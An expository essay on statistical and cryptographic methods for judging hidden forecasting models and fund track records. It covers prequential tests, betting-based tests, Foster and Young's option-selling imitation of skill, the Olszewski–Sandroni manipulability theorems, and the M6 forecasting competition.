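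Dellsén (2025) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that fitting a theory to known data has one advantage over prediction. A scientist who has already made a prediction has a motive to manipulate the data to confirm it, while someone who builds a theory around existing data does not. This concern hardly affects public market forecasts, because nobody can easily falsify the closing price of a large stock index. It matters more for a fund that calculates and reports its own returns.

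### Judging forecasts without seeing the model

In the 1980s the statistician Philip Dawid developed an approach to statistics that he called prequential, short for "predictive sequential". A forecaster issues a forecast, sees the outcome, and then issues the next forecast. In *Prequential probability*, Dawid and Vovk state the basic principle that any measure of how well forecasts agree with events should depend only on the forecasts made and the outcomes that followed, not on the forecaster's method.

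Suppose a hidden model gives a 60% chance of a rise in the stock market on each of 250 days, and the market rises on 130 of them. If $p_i$ is the forecast probability for day $i$ and $x_i$ is 1 for a rise and 0 for a fall, one of the tests they discuss is

$$z=\frac{\sum(x_i-p_i)}{\sqrt{\sum p_i(1-p_i)}}=\frac{130-150}{\sqrt{60}}\approx-2.6.$$

If the probabilities had been right, $z$ would be approximately standard normal, so a value of −2.6 is strong evidence that they were too high. The calculation requires no knowledge of the model.

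A significance test compares the actual record with others that might have occurred, and outsiders cannot know what the model would have forecast in those cases. If the market had fallen on Tuesday, for example, the model might have issued a different forecast for Wednesday. Dawid and Vovk show that many tests can still ignore the model once the record is long enough, because the result has about the same distribution whatever the forecaster would have done. They call the requirement that a test not depend on these hypothetical forecasts the strong prequential principle.

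The tutorial *Prequential Analysis* presents the approach as a way to check a method that someone has sold you. Each forecast comes before its outcome, so the outcome cannot have helped produce it.

Probabilities can be accurate without being useful. If the market rises on 54% of days, a forecaster who says "54%" every morning will pass the test above without helping investors. An investor also needs to know whether the forecasts beat this simple rule and whether the forecaster is deliberately imitating skill.

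### What a good record leaves unknown

A firm may have changed its model partway through its track record. Suppose a fund has a true Sharpe ratio of 0.8 for six years, then switches to a worthless model for two. Its expected ratio over all eight years is still 0.6. The true ratio drops by 0.8 between the two periods, but the standard error of the estimated difference is $\sqrt{1/6+1/2}$, or 0.82, so an observer probably couldn't detect the change from the returns.

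The eight years would still be a genuine record of the firm, including its decisions about when to change models, but an investor might mistake them for a test of the current model. If the firm had published a hash of its code at the start, an auditor could later confirm that the code was unchanged and rerun it to see whether it produced the published forecasts.

A record also does not show why a model works. Douglas and Magnus discuss Bode's law, an eighteenth-century formula for the distances of the planets from the sun. It correctly predicted the distance of Uranus and the location of the asteroid belt, although nobody knew of a mechanism behind it. Its prediction for Neptune, discovered in 1846, was wrong by almost 30%. A theory that explained the spacing would have made other predictions astronomers could check. Investors in a hidden model have only its record, so they cannot tell whether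 it exploits a lasting feature of markets or a temporary one, such as an unusual period of falling interest rates.

When nobody can inspect a model, it is hard to know when it has stopped working. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 loses money in about 16% of years, while one that no longer works loses money in half of them. If investors thought there was a 10% chance that the strategy had failed, a losing year should raise their estimate to only 26%. By the time the returns make failure obvious, they may have lost several years of profit.

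### How long a track record has to be

The t-statistic of a track record is roughly the annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of its length in years:

$$t\approx SR\sqrt{y}.$$

If the true ratio is 0.5, the average t-statistic reaches 2 after 16 years, but the actual t-statistic will still fall below 2 by chance about half the time. For an 80% chance of reaching 2, the average has to be about 2.84, which takes 32 years.

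| True Sharpe ratio | Years until the average t-statistic is 2 | Years for an 80% chance of at least 2 | Chance of at least 2 after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 | 129 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 32 | 19% |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 59% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 99% |

These figures assume independent, normally distributed returns and a constant ratio. A cutoff of 2 is stricter than the one-sided 5% test used earlier for registered plans, so the waits are longer.

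Gençay gives a real example of a strategy that held assets whose prices had been rising. It gained 55% over nine held-out years, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.49. Strategies of this type are among the best documented in finance, but the t-statistic was only about 1.5. An investor who rejected every fund with a t-statistic below 2 would miss most of the moderately good ones, but a lower threshold would let in more worthless ones.

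Measuring returns more often does little to improve the estimate of a fund's average return. Five years of returns contain 60 monthly observations or about 1,260 daily ones, but the daily Sharpe ratio is smaller by enough to offset the larger sample, so the t-statistic is the same. Daily data give a better estimate of volatility, but the average return still depends on the fund's starting and ending values.

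### Why many bets may count as a few

More independent bets do shorten the wait. If a fund divides its risk equally among $m$ strategies, each with a true ratio $S$, and the average correlation between them is $\rho$, the expected t-statistic is

$$t\approx S\sqrt{\frac{m\,y}{1+(m-1)\rho}}.$$

With $S=0.5$, the average t-statistic reaches 2 after the following number of years.

| Number of strategies | No correlation | Correlation of 0.2 | Correlation of 0.5 |
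|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 6.4 | 10 |
| 16 | 1 | 4 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 0.16 (two months) | 3.3 | 8.1 |

A hundred uncorrelated strategies reduce the wait from 16 years to two months. With a correlation of 0.5, no number of strategies can reduce it below eight years, because they tend to make and lose money together.

A trader who wins 52% of even-money bets needs about 2,500 of them for an average t-statistic of 2. At one bet per trading day, that takes ten years. At a hundred independent bets a day, it takes five weeks, which is why high-frequency traders can demonstrate skill so quickly. But if the hundred bets are all on technology shares and have a correlation of 0.2, they provide about as much evidence as five independent ones, and it takes about two years.

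Outsiders usually cannot make this calculation for a hidden model because they do not see the trades, so they have reason to be wary when a firm cites its "50,000 successful trades" as a sample size. Testing the whole fund's returns is safer because any correlation among the trades already shows up in them as higher volatility.

### Tests that an investor can check every day

The calculations so far assume that the investor chooses a date in advance and tests the record once. In practice, investors look at new results as they arrive and may act as soon as a fund looks good. If someone tests a worthless fund at the end of every year for ten years, and counts a t-statistic beyond 1.96 in either direction as significant, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%. With unlimited checking, it approaches certainty.

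A test based on betting avoids this. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each of the hidden model's forecasts, at odds that would be fair if the model had no skill. The gambler can never bet more than the money in hand. If the model has no skill, the gambler's capital does not tend to grow, so large winnings are evidence of skill. *Betting on Bets* (2026) describes the gambler as a sceptic because the gambler bets against the hypothesis being tested, here that the model has no skill.

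Suppose the model predicts each month whether a share price will rise or fall, and someone without skill would be right half the time. The gambler stakes a fraction $\lambda$ of the current capital on every prediction. A correct one multiplies the capital by $1+\lambda$ and a wrong one by $1-\lambda$. If the chance of being right is never above 50%, whatever has happened before, the expected capital after the next bet is at most

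$$W\left[\tfrac12(1+\lambda)+\tfrac12(1-\lambda)\right]=W,$$

where $W$ is the capital before it.

Suppose the gambler stops as soon as the capital reaches 20. No stopping rule can raise the average result of such bets above the initial 1. If the chance of ever reaching 20 is $c$, those cases alone contribute at least $20c$ to the average, so $20c\le1$ and $c$ is at most 5%. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. The 5% limit applies to the whole sequence of bets, so an investor can check the capital daily and stop at any time without raising the chance of a false success above it.

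With a stake of 20%, some possible records would give these results.

| Correct predictions | Capital |
|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 1.8 |
| 36 of 60 | 3.3 |
| 60 of 120 | 0.09 |
| 72 of 120 | 11.2 |
| 90 of 150 | 20.5 |

Seven correct predictions out of ten do not even double the test's betting capital. A model that is right 60% of the time will typically need about 150 predictions to multiply that capital by 20, which takes more than twelve years at one prediction a month.

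Dawid and Vovk show that a gambler's capital can be the ratio of the probabilities that two forecasters gave to the actual outcomes. Here, one forecaster gives each prediction a 60% chance of being right and the other gives it 50%. A correct prediction multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and a wrong one by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. A capital of 11.2 therefore means that the record is 11.2 times as probable if the model is right 60% of the time as if it is guessing.

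### The cost and the assumptions of the betting test

The betting test allows results to be checked at any time, but it is less likely to detect real skill. A conventional 5% test after exactly 158 predictions requires 90 correct ones, and a model with 60% accuracy would pass it about 80% of the time. The same model would pass the betting test about 65% of the time with the same 158 predictions. A record of 90 out of 158 would pass the conventional test but might leave the gambler with only 3.4 units. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) criticizes betting tests for this loss of power and proposes an alternative for studies with a fixed maximum length.

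*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026), which uses the same method to monitor medical trials, explains that the best stake depends on the size of the effect the researcher expects. If a model is right 55% of the time and a gambler stakes 20% of the capital on each prediction, the losses cancel out the gains. With a stake of 10%, the capital would typically reach 20 after about 600 predictions. Low capital therefore does not show that a model is worthless, because the stake may have been wrong or the record too short.

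The odds must be set so that a forecaster without skill can expect no gain. If the market rises in 60% of months, a forecaster who always says "up" will be right 60% of the time and will pass the even-money test after about 150 months. To prevent this, a successful bet on a rise should pay two-thirds of the stake, and a successful bet on a fall should pay one and a half times the stake.

The gambler must also fix each stake before the outcome, and the forecasts need reliable timestamps. The outcomes need not be independent over time, because the test requires only that each bet is fair given everything that came before. But a hundred predictions about the same day cannot count as a hundred successive bets if their outcomes arrive together. *Propose, Don't Judge* (2026), which tests signals for choosing stocks, reduces each day to a single rank correlation, like the information coefficient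 in the OLIVIA study. Its bets cover only days after the signal was submitted. The test shows whether the signal predicts returns, but not whether the profit would cover trading costs.

The 5% limit applies to a single record, so it does not protect investors from a forecaster who seals many sets of forecasts and shows only the best.

An investor can use the same method to watch for a model that has stopped working. Dawid and Vovk's gambler bets against a forecaster at odds that are fair if the forecaster's probabilities are right. If a firm claims that its model is right 60% of the time, the gambler bets that the accuracy has fallen to 50%. Each wrong prediction multiplies the gambler's capital by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, and each correct one by 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. If the accuracy has fallen to 50%, the capital will typically reach 20 times its starting value after about 147 predictions, or seven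 months of daily predictions.

While the model still works, this gambler loses steadily and may have almost nothing left when the model fails. To keep the test sensitive, the investor can start a new gambler with one unit every year. Each new gambler carries its own 5% risk of a false alarm, so restarting every year for ten years raises the overall risk unless the investor requires each gambler to reach 200 units instead of 20.

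## How forecasters without skill can pass a test

The betting test limits how often a forecaster without skill will look skilled. But some unskilled forecasters can get better results than they would by guessing, because they know how others will judge their record and can shape it accordingly. A fund manager, for example, can produce steady gains by accepting a small chance of ruin. Foster and Young (2007) proved in *The Hedge Fund Game* that a manager with no skill has a surprisingly high chance of copying a highly skilled manager's returns if investors cannot see what the fund holds.

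Suppose that each year a fund makes a bet that loses everything with probability 0.1 and otherwise gains 11.1%. The bet is fair, because $0.9\times1.111+0.1\times0=1$, so the manager adds nothing on average. But the fund has a $0.9^5$, or 59%, chance of getting through five years without a loss. If it does, it will have grown 69% more than a safe investment.

The same trick works for any target. A fair bet that multiplies the fund by $x$ or wipes it out must succeed with probability $1/x$. To beat a benchmark by the factors $x_1,x_2,\dots,x_T$ in successive years, the manager needs $T$ such bets to succeed, which has probability

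$$\frac{1}{x_1x_2\cdots x_T}.$$

The table gives Foster and Young's figures for a manager who imitates the same excess return every year.

| Excess return imitated each year | Chance of lasting 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

Daily reports would not help investors, because the manager could make a smaller bet each day and keep the same overall chance of success. The deflated Sharpe ratio would not help either, because a fund that has not yet crashed has no large losses on record.

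If a fund with hidden positions earned 12% above the risk-free rate every year for five years, its returns would be overwhelming evidence of skill under a conventional test. But an unskilled manager could produce the same returns with a probability of $1/1.12^5$, or 57%.

Ville's inequality implies that no unskilled manager can beat these odds. *A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) proposes a test of fund returns based on this kind of limit. To pass at the 5% level, a fund must grow to 20 times what the same money would be worth in its benchmark. That takes about 31 years if the fund beats its benchmark by 10% every year, and about 101 years if it beats it by 3%. Investors can speed up the test if they know that the fund's losses are limited. If it can never fall more than 20% behind its benchmark in one period, they can calculate as though they had borrowed to invest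 five times as much. But they can seldom know this without seeing the fund's positions.

### How options make the bet practical

Foster and Young describe an imaginary manager, Oz, who starts with $100 million. He sells options that each pay the buyer $1 million if the stock market rises by more than a certain amount during the year. He sets that amount so that the chance of paying is 10%, and charges the expected cost of $100,000 for each option. Selling 111 options brings in $11.1 million, which gives him just enough to pay every buyer if the market rises that far. He puts all the money in government bills that yield 4%.

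In nine years out of ten, the options expire worthless and the fund ends the year with $115.5 million. In the tenth, Oz pays the buyers $111 million and leaves his investors with about $4.5 million in interest. He charges a common hedge-fund fee of 2% of the assets plus 20% of the gains above the benchmark. His expected fees over five years exceed $19 million, even though he cannot predict the market.

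If nobody will buy such an all-or-nothing option, Oz can build a close substitute from ordinary ones. He sells an option that pays when an index ends above some level, and buys another that pays when the index ends above a slightly higher level. The second option limits his loss on the first.

Real versions would be harder to recognize. Andrew Lo's example is a fund that sells insurance against a fall of more than about 7% in the S&P 500 over the next one to three months. Such a fund collects premiums in most months and loses heavily in a crash. Foster and Young cite evidence from Agarwal and Naik that many stock-based hedge funds have returns resembling those from selling this insurance, but note that this does not show the managers meant to mislead anyone. A manager who sincerely believes in a worthless strategy may take the same risks.

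### Why delayed bonuses and clawbacks do not remove the problem

A manager without skill can have a good chance of collecting a bonus even if investors withhold it until the end. Suppose the bonus is 20% of the excess gain after ten years, during which the benchmark doubles. Someone who imitates an excess return of 3% a year has a 74% chance of collecting 13.8% of the fund's original value, or $13.8 million for a $100 million fund. The delay means the fake record has to last longer, but the imitator can choose a target modest enough that the record is likely to survive.

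A clawback lets investors recover past bonuses after later losses. An imitator loses nothing to it if the contract ends before the crash, and otherwise loses at most the bonuses already paid. A high-water mark allows bonuses only on gains above the fund's previous peak, so it doesn't block bonuses at a fund that rises every year until it collapses. Foster and Young concluded in a revised version of *The Hedge Fund Game* (2008) that neither high-water marks nor delayed bonuses are enough to separate skilled managers from unskilled ones.

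Managers could also be required to invest in their own funds. This deters a manager who fears losing money, but the fund's bets are fair, so they do not reduce the expected value of the manager's stake. The manager may also be able to cancel the risk by privately buying the same options that the fund sells.

Penalties for poor returns seem more promising. Suppose a manager must leave a deposit $D$ with a third party and will lose it if the fund collapses. Let $F$ be the fee for success and $X$ the total factor by which the fund must beat the benchmark. A skilled manager could have invested the deposit privately and gained $D(X-1)$, so will take the job only if $F>D(X-1)$. An unskilled manager has a $1/X$ chance of earning the fee and otherwise loses the deposit, so will take the job if

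$$\frac{F}{X}>D\left(1-\frac1X\right),$$

which is the same condition. With a deposit of $10 million and the five-year target of 69%, both managers require a fee above $6.9 million. A penalty large enough to keep out the imitator therefore keeps out the skilled manager too.

This last argument assumes that both managers care only about expected earnings. But many people would not accept a 41% chance of losing $10 million of their own money, so large penalties would deter some imitators. The same penalties would deter cautious managers with real skill, who could still lose the money through bad luck.

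### What seeing the positions would change

An investor who could see Oz's positions would find only government bills and 111 options sold. The investor could easily calculate that one market rise could wipe out the fund, and that the extra 11.1% was payment for taking this risk. Auditors checking the returns would find nothing wrong, because the gains are real. In 2008, according to Foster and Young, hedge funds had to give investors regular audited statements of gains and losses but often disclosed neither their positions nor their strategies.

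*Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010), the final version of their work, concludes that postponed bonuses and clawbacks will not stop this behaviour unless investors can also see positions and strategies, and that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by past returns alone. Disclosure does not fully solve the problem, however. The 2007 paper warns that it is extremely difficult to design a risk measure that a manager cannot evade with options, and a monthly list of holdings would miss a bet that the fund opened and closed between reports.

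These results show what an unskilled manager can do, but they don't measure how many managers do it. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* reaches a more optimistic conclusion about pay, and proposes contracts that remove the incentive to make such bets. It builds on a model in which managers and investors learn about the manager's skill together, so an unskilled manager doesn't know at the start that they lack skill.

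### Calibrated forecasts from someone who knows nothing

Forecasters who publish probabilities can also appear skilled when they are not. A forecaster is calibrated if the market rises on about 60% of the days when they give a 60% chance of a rise, on about 30% of the days when they give a 30% chance, and so on. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that someone who states the true probabilities will eventually be calibrated.

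A simpler test compares the average forecast with the share of days on which the market rose. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a rule that passes this test without knowledge of the market. The forecaster keeps a running total of forecasts minus outcomes, counting a rise as 1 and a fall as 0. The forecast is 50% when the total is zero, 100% when it is negative, and 0% when it is positive. The total always stays within one-half of zero. After 250 days, the average forecast is therefore within 0.2 percentage points of the share of days with a rise, whatever the market did.

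These forecasts would fail a proper calibration test, because the market would not rise on every day with a 100% forecast. No fixed rule can guarantee calibration. If the market fell whenever the forecast was 50% or more and rose whenever it was lower, the high forecasts would always be too high and the low ones too low.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing each forecast at random, because the market cannot react to a forecast that has not yet been drawn. If the draws use the right odds, the forecasts will eventually be calibrated with probability one for every possible sequence of rises and falls.

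One simple method uses only forecasts that are multiples of 10%, from 0% to 100%. Suppose the market has risen on 13 of the 20 days with a 50% forecast, three more than expected, and on 14 of the 25 days with a 60% forecast, one fewer than expected. So far, 50% has been too low and 60% too high. The forecaster now chooses 50% with probability one-quarter and 60% with probability three-quarters, in inverse proportion to the two errors. A rise in the market tends to increase the error at 50% and reduce the error at 60%, while a fall does the opposite. In both cases, these probabilities make the two effects nearly cancel.

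The forecaster can always find a forecast to repeat or a pair of neighbouring forecasts like this, because 0% can never be too high and 100% can never be too low. Over a long record, every forecast the forecaster uses often will be right to within about one step of the scale, and smaller steps give a closer match. The method needs only the forecaster's own past results.

### The theorem on testing experts

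A tester might hope that a cleverer test would expose such a forecaster. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that this is impossible for a very broad class of tests. Let $f$ be a complete theory, which gives the probability of a rise after every possible history of rises and falls. Let $T(f)$ be the set of histories after which the test rejects that theory. They assume that:

1. The test rarely rejects a true theory. If $P^f$ is the probability of events according to $f$, then $P^f(T(f))\le\varepsilon$ for every $f$.
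2. The verdict at any time depends only on the outcomes so far and the forecasts that the theory made along the way.

Then, for any small $\delta>0$, an ignorant forecaster can choose a theory at random, from some distribution $\zeta$, so that for every history $s$,

$$\zeta\left(\{f:\ s\in T(f)\}\right)\le\varepsilon+\delta.$$

If a test passes every true expert at least 95% of the time, someone who knows nothing can pass it with a probability as close to 95% as they like, whatever the outcomes and however long the record. The forecaster randomizes only once, at the start. This result applies to calibration tests and to tests that compare the probabilities two theories gave to the actual outcomes.

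The second assumption is Dawid and Vovk's prequential principle, without which nobody could judge a hidden model. In *A Nonmanipulable Test* (2009), Olszewski and Sandroni, who proved the theorem, describe such results as a difficulty for the principle when forecasters may be strategic.

*An informational Ponzi-scheme* (Silva, 2020) gives a one-day example of how a forecaster who knows nothing can pass a test. A forecaster who gives at least a 50% chance of rain passes if it rains, and one who gives less passes if it stays dry. An expert who knows that the true chance is $p$ passes with probability $\max(p,1-p)$, which is at least one-half. Someone who knows nothing can choose a forecast by flipping a coin, and will pass half the time whether or not it rains. This matches the expert's chance of passing in the hardest case, when $p$ is one-half.

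The general proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. Nature chooses a sequence of outcomes, and the forecaster wins by passing. If nature first had to reveal the probabilities it would use, the forecaster could announce them as a theory and win with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The minimax theorem shows that, under certain technical conditions, a player who can randomize loses almost nothing by having to choose without knowing the opponent's plan. The forecaster can therefore choose a theory at random in a way that wins with probability of at least about $1-\varepsilon$ against every sequence. The technical conditions hold because the test is assumed not to depend on forecasts about other histories.

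This argument shows that a winning strategy exists, but the strategy may be hard to compute. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra found a test that takes a great deal of computation to manipulate. The strategy also requires the forecaster to know the test. Olszewski and Sandroni show that no single random strategy can pass all such tests, so a tester benefits from keeping the choice of test secret. But if the forecaster knows how likely the tester is to pick each test, a strategy that requires no skill can pass again.

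### Tests that require seeing much of the model

There are tests that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg found one in 2006, and Olszewski and Sandroni later constructed another that does not need one of the first test's mathematical assumptions. To use either test, the tester must have the forecaster's whole theory at the start, including what the forecaster would predict after events that never happen.

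The later test begins with a list of possible sequences, such as a rise every day. For each one, the tester works out how many days the market would have to follow it for the match to be very improbable under the theory. For example, if the theory treats every day as a coin flip, five rises in a row have a probability of 1 in 32. A simplified version of the test rejects the theory if the market follows any listed sequence for that long. The cutoff for "very improbable" gets lower down the list so that the probabilities add up to less than the chosen error rate, which limits the risk of rejecting a true expert. To make these calculations, the tester needs to know the theory's forecasts along sequences that the market may never follow.

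If a firm keeps its model hidden, outsiders see only the forecasts it makes for the history that actually happens. Over 20 days of rises and falls, they see 20 forecasts, while a complete theory contains $2^{20}-1$, or about a million, because it has a forecast for every sequence of rises and falls that could come before each day. A firm could let an auditor run its sealed code on invented histories, but a real model may also use news, company accounts and thousands of prices, which the auditor would have to invent too. Doing this would give the auditor access to much of the model.

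In *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) proved that an ignorant forecaster can survive any fixed number of periods of any test that rarely rejects a true expert, even one that examines the complete theory. The special tests ensure only that every random strategy will fail on some sequences if the record can continue without limit. Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that an ignorant forecaster is likely to meet one of those sequences, and they do not recommend their own test.

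### Comparing forecasters with one another

Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, get around the theorem by testing more than one forecaster. Suppose one puts the chance of an event at 40% on the same days that another puts it at 30%. The event cannot happen on both 40% and 30% of those days, so if they keep disagreeing like this, at least one must be wrong. The test checks calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. A true expert always passes in the long run, whatever the others do. If a true expert is among those tested, a false one fails under all but a small set of possible truths, though "small" is a technical term and does not imply a low probability.

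The test is less useful if all the forecasters are ignorant. A stricter version will usually prevent two ignorant forecasters from passing together, but it also fails some true experts. Ignorant forecasters who coordinate their random choices can still pass together. Investors who compare several hidden models therefore need reason to believe that the firms are independent and that at least one of them knows something.

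Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proposed comparing two forecasters by the probabilities each had assigned to the outcomes that occurred. If one is a true expert, the other can be far from the truth in only a limited number of periods and still win. The comparison doesn't help when both are impostors, since one of them will still win. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) allows a third verdict, that the evidence is inconclusive, which seems sensible for two firms whose forecasts barely differ.

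### Excluding forecasts near 50%

The theorem requires a test to pass every true expert, including one who correctly says that each day is a coin flip. An investor has little use for that expert. Olszewski and Sandroni show what happens if the tester refuses to consider theories whose forecasts stay too close to 50%. For a theory with forecasts $f_t$ over $m$ periods, they require

$$\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^{m}(f_t-0.5)^2>\delta$$

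along every history that the theory considers possible. The theory then passes only if it gave the actual outcomes at least $K$ times the probability that coin flips would have given them. Over a long enough record, a true expert who meets the requirement will probably pass, while every ignorant strategy will probably fail under at least one of the permitted theories.

With $K=20$, this is close to the betting test, in which a gambler's capital has to grow twentyfold. The theorem does not apply to the betting test for the same reason: the test does not guarantee a pass to an expert who has nothing useful to say. The drawback is that it requires a long record. If a model correctly gives a 52% chance to every move it predicts, the ratio will typically take about 3,700 predictions, or 15 years of daily forecasts, to reach 20.

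Restricting the theories that forecasters may submit does not always prevent those without skill from passing. Olszewski and Sandroni show that their result on fixed records still holds if the tester permits only exchangeable theories, under which the order of the outcomes does not affect their probability.

### Prior beliefs and the cost of knowledge

The theorem compares the ignorant forecaster with an expert in the worst case, which Silva argues makes testing look more hopeless than it is. If every chance of rain between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, the expert in the one-day example passes 75% of the time on average and the ignorant forecaster passes 50% of the time. A tester who begins with even odds that the forecaster is a fake should raise the probability of a fake to two-thirds after a failed test. (Silva gives three-quarters, apparently by mistake.) Repeated tests would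 then distinguish experts from fakes.

This reply depends on the prior beliefs being roughly right. If the market is almost always close to a coin flip, the expert's advantage nearly disappears. Silva also describes how a fake expert can keep a good reputation permanently. The expert uses what clients reveal to advise other clients, and the good advice attracts more clients with more information. The forecasts are accurate, but they do not come from the expert's claimed talent and would get worse if the clients left. Investors in a hidden model could likewise be wrong to believe a firm that says its forecasts come from an algorithm.

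In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) redefine an expert as someone who may know no more than anyone else at first but, unlike a charlatan, can learn more at a cost. Under one contract they consider, the forecaster receives a fee, names the least likely outcome, and pays a penalty if that outcome occurs.

Suppose there are two possible outcomes and two possible models, each giving a different outcome a 75% chance. For $3, an expert can run a study that identifies the right model 75% of the time. A forecaster who accepts the test receives a $35 fee but risks an $80 penalty. A charlatan who thinks both outcomes equally likely will refuse, because he expects to lose $5 ($80 × ½ − $35). The study lowers the expert's chance of paying the penalty from one-half to three-eighths, which reduces the expected penalty to $30. The expert will therefore accept, expecting to gain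 $2 ($35 − $30 − $3). Without the study, an expert who didn't know which model was right would require a fee of at least $40, and every charlatan would accept at that fee too.

The contract keeps out only charlatans who are unsure of the outcome. One who is more than about 56% confident of either outcome will expect a profit and sign. An overconfident forecaster with a worthless model, perhaps a common type in finance, would therefore sign. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract that every expert would accept can deter every charlatan, because a charlatan may happen to hold any belief that an expert could reach by studying. Their result also assumes that forecasters care only about expected money, that the tester can collect the penalty, and that the tester knows roughly how much the study costs and how much it helps.

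### Market calls, profits and short records

The theorem is much less help to an ignorant forecaster predicting whether a price will rise or fall. Someone who flips a coin for each call will be right about half the time whatever the market does, and no strategy can guarantee better. The theorem doesn't cover a test that requires 60% accuracy, because such a test may reject a true expert in an unpredictable market. However, forecasters can easily inflate their accuracy if they choose their own questions. The prediction "The index will not fall by more than 7% this month" will usually be right because such falls are rare, which is also why selling insurance against them is usually profitable. The betting test removes this advantage by using fair odds.

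Calibrated forecasts are not necessarily profitable. The theorem also does not cover a requirement to make money after costs, because an expert who knew that no profit was possible would fail that requirement.

Foster and Young's imitation is the greater danger for tests based on profit, and the cost of betting barely reduces it. If the yearly bet with a 59% chance of lasting five years also cost the manager 1% of the fund each year, the chance of reaching the same final value could still be as high as 56%. The imitation works because outsiders see only returns. If a firm publishes every trade in advance and lets outsiders calculate the profit, they can see when the firm is selling insurance against a crash.

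On short records, an unskilled forecaster may pass a test without a strategy. Suppose someone announces a 60% chance of a rise on each of 20 days. A calibration test that wrongly rejects true experts no more than 5% of the time might accept anything from 8 to 16 rises. If the market is really a coin flip, the forecaster will pass 87% of the time.

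## Contests and outside tests of hidden models

A firm can let outsiders test its model without publishing it, usually by sending forecasts to an organiser on a schedule. It can also give the organiser a program to run on unseen data, leave a copy of the model with a trusted third party (escrow), or provide a mathematical proof that a particular model produced each forecast.

| Test | Whom the parties have to trust | Cheats that remain |
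|---|---|---|
| Scheduled forecasts | The organiser, to date and score the forecasts honestly | Entering under several names, switching models, hiding a risk of collapse |
| Submitted code | The organiser, not to copy the model or leak the test data | Training on the "unseen" period, submitting many versions |
| Escrow | The third party, to keep the copy secret and unchanged | Depositing many models, trading with a different one |
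| Cryptographic proof | Nobody for the calculation, but someone has to vouch for the input data | Committing to many models, training on leaked data |

An organiser who receives only forecasts cannot tell whether a model or a person made them. With the code, the organiser can run the model twice to see whether it gives the same answer, or run it on randomly generated prices, where any apparent skill points to a leak. But the organiser could also steal the code. Numerai, a hedge fund that runs a forecasting tournament, normally receives only predictions but will run a participant's model on request. Numerai's *FAQ* warns that the company can then open the model and advises anyone uncomfortable with this to send only predictions.

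A firm can place a copy of its model in escrow with a third party, so that an auditor can rerun it a year later and compare its output with the forecasts the firm published. This works only if the third party has no reason to trade on the model or sell it.

*Trustless Machine Learning Contracts* (2018) proposes running submitted models on Ethereum, a public blockchain whose many computers all check the same calculation, so that nobody has to trust the organiser's arithmetic. Data on a public blockchain is open to everyone, so this would not suit a firm that wants to keep its model secret. The protocol also doesn't identify entrants, so it cannot stop one person from entering many times.

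### Proving which model made a forecast

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A firm can use one to prove that the model it committed to in January produced today's forecast.

Suppose the model multiplies two public numbers by secret weights of 3 and 5 and adds the results. In January the firm publishes each weight in locked form. The lock works like a cryptographic hash, except that anyone can do simple arithmetic on locked numbers without opening them. Today's public inputs are 2 and 1, so the forecast is 3 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 11. The firm and a tester then have this exchange:

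1. The firm invents a dummy model with random weights, 40 and 17. It publishes them in locked form and announces that the dummy's output for today's inputs is 97.
2. The tester picks a random number, 7.
3. The firm reveals the dummy weights plus seven times the real ones, which gives 61 and 52.
4. The tester combines the locked numbers in the same way and confirms that they match 61 and 52. The tester also checks that 61 × 2 + 52 × 1, which is 174, equals 97 + 7 × 11.

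If the firm had claimed a forecast of 12, the last sum would have been 181 and the check would have failed. The firm could still have passed by announcing 90 as the dummy's output, but only if it had known that the tester would pick 7. In a real test, the tester chooses from a range so large that the firm has almost no chance of guessing the number.

The tester learns nothing about the weights, 3 and 5, because the firm has mixed them with random numbers that it never uses again. Real systems use clock-style arithmetic that wraps around at a huge number, since otherwise the size of the results would hint at the weights. The forecasts themselves may still reveal the model. With a model this simple, anyone could work out both weights from two forecasts.

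Cryptographers have built similar proofs for neural networks. A hash can replace the tester as the source of the random number, so anyone can check the proof later. Producing such a proof takes far more computation than running the model.

The proof would look the same if the firm had tried 1,000 models and committed to the one with the best backtest, or had trained the model on data containing the answers. A firm could also prove that it trained the model on a particular file, but this would not show that the file was free of look-ahead or that the firm had trained no other models. Private inputs are another weakness, because if one of them is the firm's own "sentiment score", an employee can type in a guess and the proof will still be valid.

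### The M6 competition

M6, the sixth in a series of forecasting contests run by the statistician Spyros Makridakis, had twelve four-week rounds between March 2022 and early 2023 and offered $300,000 in prizes (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023, *The M6 forecasting competition*). Before each round, teams submitted forecasts and a portfolio for 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds.

For the forecasting score, each team gave the probability that each asset's return would rank in the bottom fifth of the 100 assets, the next fifth, and so on. The benchmark forecast was a 20% chance of each fifth for every asset. The investment score was the portfolio's total return divided by the standard deviation of its daily returns. The benchmark portfolio held equal amounts of all 100 assets.

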